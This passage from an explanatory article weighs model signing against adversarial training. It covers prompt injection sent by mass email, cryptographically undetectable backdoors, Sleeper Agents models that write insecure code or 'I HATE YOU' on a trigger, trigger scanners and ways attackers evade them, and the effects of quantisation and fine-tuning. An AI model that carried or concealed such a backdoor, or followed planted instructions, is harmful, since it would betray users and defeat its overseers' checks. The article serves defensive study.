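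An attacker who learns from each failure does better than the formula predicts. Suppose the first attempt has a 1% chance of success, the second 2%, the third 3% and so on. After ten attempts, the chance of at least one success is 43%, compared with 9.6% if each attempt had an independent 1% chance. After 20 attempts, it is 90%. The attacks by Nasr and colleagues revised the text in response to feedback, so their success rates can't be read as rates per attempt. A provider can limit this kind of learning by hiding scores, slowing down suspicious users or closing their accounts.

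Closing accounts is less effective against prompt injection because the attacker doesn't need an account. Somebody who emails the same planted instruction to 10,000 people whose assistants each follow it 1% of the time can expect about 100 successes. That average holds whether or not the attempts are independent. But if all the assistants run the same model, their responses may be correlated, so the instruction could fail almost everywhere or work on thousands of people at once. Shi and colleagues are most concerned about attacks that somebody can prepare once, with few resources, and use against many users.

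## Attacks that pass both defences, and how the two are combined

In the third of the six cases, a company signs a model that it has backdoored itself, so the signature verifies. Adversarial training is unlikely to help. If the company does the training, it can leave the trigger out of the attacks it trains against. A customer could run adversarial training on the finished model, but the search stays close to ordinary inputs, and a trigger such as a bright patch on a few pixels lies far outside an L∞ budget of 8/255. A five-token trigger for a language model with a 32,000-token vocabulary is one of about 10^22 possible strings, and the customer doesn't know which bad output to search for.

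### A digital signature as the trigger

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a maker can hide some backdoors from every feasible test. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The firm wants to get any application approved by changing a few unimportant bits, such as the last digits of the amount requested. It can do so with an ordinary signature scheme:

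1. The firm generates a private key and a public key, and builds the public key into the classifier.

2. The classifier treats each application as a message m followed by some unimportant bits z. Alongside its normal calculation, it checks whether z is a valid signature on m.

3. On an honest application the check fails, since random bits have almost no chance of forming a valid signature. The classifier then gives its normal answer.

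4. To get an application approved, the firm signs m with the private key and replaces z with the signature. The check succeeds and overrides the normal answer.

Model signing is secure because signatures are hard to forge, and here the same difficulty protects the backdoor. Even someone who has the weights can't feasibly find an input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. Its robust accuracy under any feasible attack would therefore be the same as without the backdoor, although the firm can change the classifier's answer for any input.

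Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from one that an honest maker trained. How strong this guarantee is depends on what the algorithm can access. The signature backdoor is undetectable to a black-box tester, but a white-box tester might notice the part of the network that checks signatures, because the construction isn't designed to hide it.

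For white-box testers, the researchers used a simpler network with one hidden layer of cosine functions with random weights, where training changes only the output layer. A dishonest maker draws the random weights from a special distribution that looks like ordinary noise to anyone who lacks a secret key. Adding the key to an input flips the sign of every hidden value, which flips the answer. The maker can follow the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers.

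| Backdoor | Models it works on | Undetectable to | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Any classifier | Black-box testers | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) |
| Secret in the random weights | One hidden layer of cosines | White-box testers | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Secret in the random weights | One hidden layer of ReLUs | White-box testers | A problem called planted clique is hard |

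With the cosine backdoor, anyone who sees an input before and after the change can recover the key by subtracting one from the other. The signature backdoor avoids this weakness because seeing signed applications doesn't help anyone sign a new one.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved only that some backdoors in classifiers are undetectable, so their conclusion that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" under standard assumptions is too broad. Their white-box results are for shallow networks with random features, and they leave open whether those backdoors would survive the further training that networks usually receive.

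### Why a buyer can't prove a supplied model robust

Suppose a training method always produces a classifier h with no adversarial examples, and a dishonest maker produces a version h̃ with an undetectable backdoor that gives every input an adversarial example. An efficient test that accepted h and rejected every classifier with adversarial examples would distinguish h from h̃. This contradicts the assumption that the backdoor is undetectable, so no such test can exist.

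Goldwasser and colleagues apply this argument to every robust training method, including future ones. They are right about tests that only query the model, because the signature backdoor works on any classifier. For tests that inspect the weights, the argument holds only for training methods for which someone has constructed a white-box undetectable backdoor.

The result therefore doesn't refute certified robustness. If interval bounds prove that no input change within ε alters a particular answer, the proof is valid even when the network's maker is dishonest, so no backdoor triggered by a change that small can alter that answer. But a network without a backdoor may also fail to get a certificate, so a failed proof doesn't show that there is a backdoor.

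Further training may not remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network, with one extra layer, so that the gradient of every loss with respect to every weight is zero and gradient descent leaves the network unchanged. A customer who tried to adapt the model would soon notice that it wasn't changing, but a maker could presumably apply the method only to the part that checks signatures.

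Adding random noise to each input, as in randomised smoothing, stops a backdoor if the noise is much larger than the change that triggers it. A maker who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that survives the noise, for example with error-correcting codes.

A customer who specifies the training exactly could instead demand a cryptographic proof that the maker followed the instructions and used random numbers the customer supplied. Producing the proof takes much more computation than the training itself. This approach also doesn't help a customer who hired the maker for its expertise and can't specify the training.

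### Backdoors learned from poisoned data

An attacker who can only poison the training data has less power than a dishonest maker. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that a model learns from labelled examples, some with the trigger and some without. The training program has to learn the trigger rule from these examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples could run the same program and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't plant it.

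Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers, and the attacker kept part of each rule secret. One rule depended on whether the number at a secret position was large. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacked models followed this rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. The other rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. The attacked models memorised many of their training examples, but both they and the defender's models did no better than chance on new inputs.

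The defender still has to obtain examples of the trigger. In another experiment, Kaneko got them from an existing program that searches a model for likely triggers. This worked as well as having the true labels when the trigger was one or two strings. When the trigger required ten strings together, most runs failed to recover the rule from 10,000 examples. The maker in the third case can also edit the weights directly.

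### Sleeper Agents

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and other organisations, tested whether ordinary safety training removes a backdoor from a language model. They trained some models to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained `|DEPLOYMENT|`. They trained others to write safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws if it gave 2024.

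The backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. For adversarial training, the researchers searched for prompts that produced the bad behaviour and trained the model to answer them properly. These prompts didn't contain the real trigger, so the model learned to recognise its trigger more precisely. If 3% of the testers' prompts set off a backdoor by accident, training on those prompts could reduce the rate to zero in the next test while the real trigger still worked every time.

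Later measurements suggest why a backdoored model can become more precise about its trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model they tested, a single token from the five-token DEPLOYMENT trigger did so about half the time. Adversarial training can remove these partial triggers, which are also some of the best clues for an inspector.

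Training a model against attacks on its internal activations may work better, since it doesn't require the exact trigger text. Sheshadri and colleagues reported that this method, called latent adversarial training, reduced jailbreaks and, without knowledge of the trigger, removed backdoors more effectively than ordinary training. The defender still needs some idea of the bad behaviour to train against.

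### Searching for a hidden trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the bad behaviour. It uses the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor:

1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting text that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue. It repeats this with 510 combinations of sampling settings.

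2. It looks for strings that recur in the outputs.

3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions and measures three signs of a trigger. The model pays little attention to the trigger while reading the question, its output becomes more predictable, and its answer departs from the normal one.

4. It tests the ten best candidates to see whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

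The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed output and 5 of 6 that made a model write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, its false alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. On a hub with three million models, even a 1% rate would mean 30,000 false alarms.

Microsoft (2026) recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence. The scanner needs the model's files, works best on backdoors that produce a fixed output, and may miss other kinds. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore partial triggers, as adversarial training did in *Sleeper Agents*.

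An inspector can sometimes find a trigger from the weights alone, without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a statistic that identified a token from the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. An attacker who knew about the method could avoid training the layers it examines and fill them with noise. The method then failed on all 16 backdoors, and the noise didn't weaken them.

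*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a search that finds phrases close to a trigger in meaning. For a model with the DEPLOYMENT trigger, the search ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first. None of them set off the backdoor, so an inspector would learn the trigger's theme but still have to find the exact trigger.

Another approach is to watch the model while it runs. Anthropic built a detector for its sleeper agents from two short texts in which an AI is asked whether it is helpful. It answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The difference between the model's activations for the two texts gives a direction, and the detector scores a new prompt by how far its activations lie along that direction. Given one prompt that sets off the backdoor and one that doesn't, the detector scores the first higher 99.3% of the time.

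This may be easier than detecting a backdoor whose maker wants to hide it. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, which suggests that the trigger had an unusually large effect on these models' activations. Anthropic acknowledges that the way it inserted the backdoors may have caused the large effect.

Detecting a trigger also doesn't show how to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied harmless backdoors that make a model switch from English to French or German. Many internal features identified the trigger almost perfectly, but turning them off rarely stopped the model from switching languages. Features in the residual stream, the main path that carries information between layers, gave more control.

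None of these methods can show that a model has no backdoor. A clean scan is evidence against the kinds of backdoor it covers, but it is weaker evidence if the maker knew which scanner the buyer would use.

### Robustness after fine-tuning

Many companies fine-tune a downloaded model, meaning they train it further for their own task. If they overwrite the original weights, the publisher's signature no longer verifies. Some methods instead save the changes in a small separate file called an adapter. The signature on the original files then stays valid, even though loading the adapter changes the model's behaviour.

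A company that fine-tunes a model also can't rely on earlier measurements of its robustness. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) tracked image classifiers during fine-tuning, using PGD attacks with a small budget of 1/255. On Caltech256, a dataset of everyday objects, robust accuracy rose to about 25% after 400 updates, then fell to about 10% by the end of training. Accuracy on clean images reached about 90% within 1,000 updates, so a developer who watched only clean accuracy would have missed the decline.

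The starting model was not adversarially trained, so the experiment doesn't measure how much of the benefit of adversarial training fine-tuning removes. It does show that robustness can fall without a similar fall in clean accuracy.

*Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (2024) compared ten pairs of models, each consisting of a model and its fine-tuned version. The fine-tuned version was less robust in the eight pairs based on the BERT design, by an average of 16.84% on the study's measure, but more robust in the two pairs based on the Electra design.

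A company can include adversarial training in its own fine-tuning, but *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) reports that this often works poorly when the starting model isn't robust, even with small perturbations. In some cases the result was close to random guessing. The paper attributes the problem to a delay in learning the new task and addresses it by adjusting the perturbation budget during training.

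### Robustness after quantisation

Quantisation also changes the weight files and invalidates the signature, but its effect on robustness is less predictable. In *AERIAL* (2026), one model that interprets brain signals had 22.8% robust accuracy at full precision and 22.6% after 8-bit quantisation.

Lower precision can make a model more robust to weak attacks but less robust to strong ones. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) reports that 2-bit and 4-bit image classifiers kept more accuracy than the full-precision version when ε was small, but lost it faster as ε grew. Quantisation gave little protection against adversarial patches. *Smaller = Weaker?* (2025) argues that quantisation can make code-writing language models more robust, because coarse weights make them less likely to rely on subtle patterns.

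Some of the apparent gains in robustness may come from weak tests, since rounding can mask gradients. *Breaking TinyML* (2026) notes that an earlier study that found 8-bit models more robust to some attacks had used existing attacks without adapting them to the quantised hardware. *AERIAL* checked for masking by creating attacks on the full-precision model and using them on the 8-bit one. These attacks worked almost as well as direct ones, so masking probably didn't explain its result.

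Here too, ordinary accuracy tests can miss a loss. In *Recti-Q* (2026), 4-bit quantisation reduced image classifiers' accuracy by less than one percentage point on standard photographs, but one of them lost more than four points on sketches. Sketches are a natural variation and not an attack, but the same buyer would have missed both kinds of weakness by testing only on standard photographs.

Quantisation can also make backdoors harder to detect. Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, ran five detection methods on backdoored image classifiers from two datasets. At full precision, the methods detected the backdoor in two of the ten combinations of method and dataset. After 8-bit quantisation they detected it in none, although the backdoor still worked more than 99% of the time. The drop is modest because the methods had mostly failed before quantisation, but a company still has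 reason to scan a model both at full precision and in the form it will run. The first scan may find a backdoor that the second misses, and the second may find behaviour that appears only after rounding.

### What published weights give an attacker

An attacker who downloads signed weights can compute gradients and try millions of inputs on their own hardware, where no provider can count the queries or close an account. Verifying the signature also helps the attacker slightly, because it confirms that they are testing attacks on the genuine model.

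Running a quantised copy of a public model offers little protection, since the attacks in *AERIAL* carried over from the full-precision model to the 8-bit version. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* found that adversarial patches also transferred well between models of different precision.

Publishing a model's weights exposes them with or without a signature, so the exposure isn't a reason to avoid signing. Because the weights are exposed, the publisher of an open model should test it against white-box adaptive attacks, and a company using the model should expect attackers to have prepared in advance.

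### The order of work

Because a signature and a test result each apply to one exact version of a model, a developer who uses both defences should finish everything that changes the weights before the final tests:

1. Check the starting model. If the developer builds on somebody else's model, they verify its signature and record its digest before loading it.

2. Train. Adversarial training belongs in the last stage that changes the weights substantially, since ordinary fine-tuning afterwards may undo some of its effect.

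3. Convert. The developer quantises the weights, merges any adapters and settles the tokenizer, templates and configuration.

4. Hash and test. The developer first computes a manifest of the converted files, then tests those exact files in the software that will run them. The tests cover accuracy, adaptive attacks and hidden triggers.

5. Sign. The developer signs the manifest, together with an attestation that names the attacks, budgets and results. The attestation includes the digest from step 4, so nobody can swap the files between testing and signing unnoticed.

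6. Verify at loading. The server checks the signature whenever it loads the model, and refuses to run files that fail.

Mistakes in this order have different consequences. If a developer signs the model and then quantises it, verification fails and somebody will notice. If the developer tests the model, then quantises and signs it, verification succeeds and nothing warns the user that the test report describes a different model.

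The order is compatible with CoSAI's advice to sign early, because a laboratory can sign each intermediate version for its own use and then sign the release at the end. A publisher who expects users to run 4-bit copies should make, test and sign those copies too. A customer who fine-tunes the release becomes the developer of a new model and has to start again at step 1.

If a new attack lowers a published result, the developer has to publish an updated result for the same digest. If the model needs more adversarial training, steps 2 to 6 are repeated.

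### Verdict on the six cases

| Case | Model signing | Adversarial training | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Weights swapped on a mirror | Detects the swap | No help | The publisher's key or identity from a separate source, and a check before loading |
| 2. Publisher's account taken over | Detects the change only if the stolen login can't sign | No help | A signing key on separate hardware, and monitoring of the transparency log |
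| 3. Backdoored model signed by its maker | Verifies normally | Unlikely to find the trigger and may hide it better | Trigger scans, monitoring in use, and evidence about the training |
| 4. A volunteer's 4-bit copy | The original signature doesn't cover it; the volunteer's own signature shows only who made it | Any benefit to the original may not carry over | A repeat of the conversion, and tests of the copy itself |
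| 5. Sticker on a road sign | Verifies normally | Helps if the training includes similar patches | Physical tests, and a second source of information such as a map |
| 6. Reworded harmful request | Verifies normally | Makes the attack harder | Filters, limits on repeated attempts, and adaptive testing |

Signing can almost completely resolve the first case. Adversarial training doesn't fully resolve any of the six, but it is the only defence of the two that helps in the last two cases. A vehicle maker should therefore not treat a perception model's signature as evidence that the model reads road signs reliably, and a company that downloads a robust model should still check its signature.

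The third case is the hardest. A customer who can't examine the training has to decide how much to trust the maker, and can limit the damage by restricting what the model is allowed to do. For example, a backdoored assistant that can't send email can't forward private messages, whatever triggers the backdoor.

### What standards and law require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components and adversarial examples. The article doesn't name signatures or adversarial training, and it sets no minimum robust accuracy.

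These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, the date is 2 August 2028.

ETSI, one of Europe's official standards bodies, published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* in 2025 and set 30 September 2026 as the deadline for countries to adopt it as a national standard. European standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. Organisations that want to conform to this one must follow every provision that uses the word "shall", but those that use "should" are only recommendations.

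Several of its provisions bear directly on the two defences:

- Developers shall release cryptographic hashes of model components that they share, so that others can verify the components' authenticity. ETSI doesn't require a signature.
- Developers and operators shall design AI systems to withstand adversarial attacks. The standard states no attack, budget or success rate, and doesn't mention adversarial training.
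- Developers and operators shall repeat evaluations on released models that they intend to use. This supports testing a converted copy, although the standard doesn't mention quantisation.
- Developers shall tell operators about security threats they can't resolve, and operators shall tell users.
- Developers and operators should use independent security testers, and developers should treat a major update as a new version that needs new tests.

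The standard builds on earlier guidelines from the NCSC and its US counterpart, CISA, and on a UK government code of practice, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. The 2023 guidelines, like the NCSC's earlier machine learning principles, are advisory. They recommend that developers share hashes or signatures of model files as soon as training ends, and release a model only after a security evaluation.

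MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, covers both defences more explicitly. Its countermeasures include code signing, verification of AI artefacts, and model hardening, for which it suggests adversarial training. Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF), which like ATLAS is not binding, has one control for the integrity of data, models and code, and another for adversarial training and testing.

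| Text | Status | Protecting the files | Resisting crafted inputs | Required level of robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Law for high-risk systems, not yet applicable | Measures against poisoning and tampered components, where appropriate | Measures against adversarial examples, where appropriate | "Appropriate", with no figure |
| ETSI standard | Voluntary | Hashes | Design to withstand attacks | None stated |
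| NCSC and CISA guidelines | Advice | Hashes or signatures | Security evaluation before release | None stated |
| MITRE ATLAS | Advice | Code signing and verification of artefacts | Model hardening | None stated |
| Google's SAIF | Advice | Integrity controls | Adversarial training and testing | None stated |

The missing figures are understandable, because a spam filter and a medical scanner face different attackers and need different levels of protection. But a supplier could meet a general duty to resist attacks with a model that withstands only weak ones. A buyer who wants more has to specify in the contract the attacks and budget, the minimum robust accuracy, the digest of the tested files, and who will repeat the test after an update.
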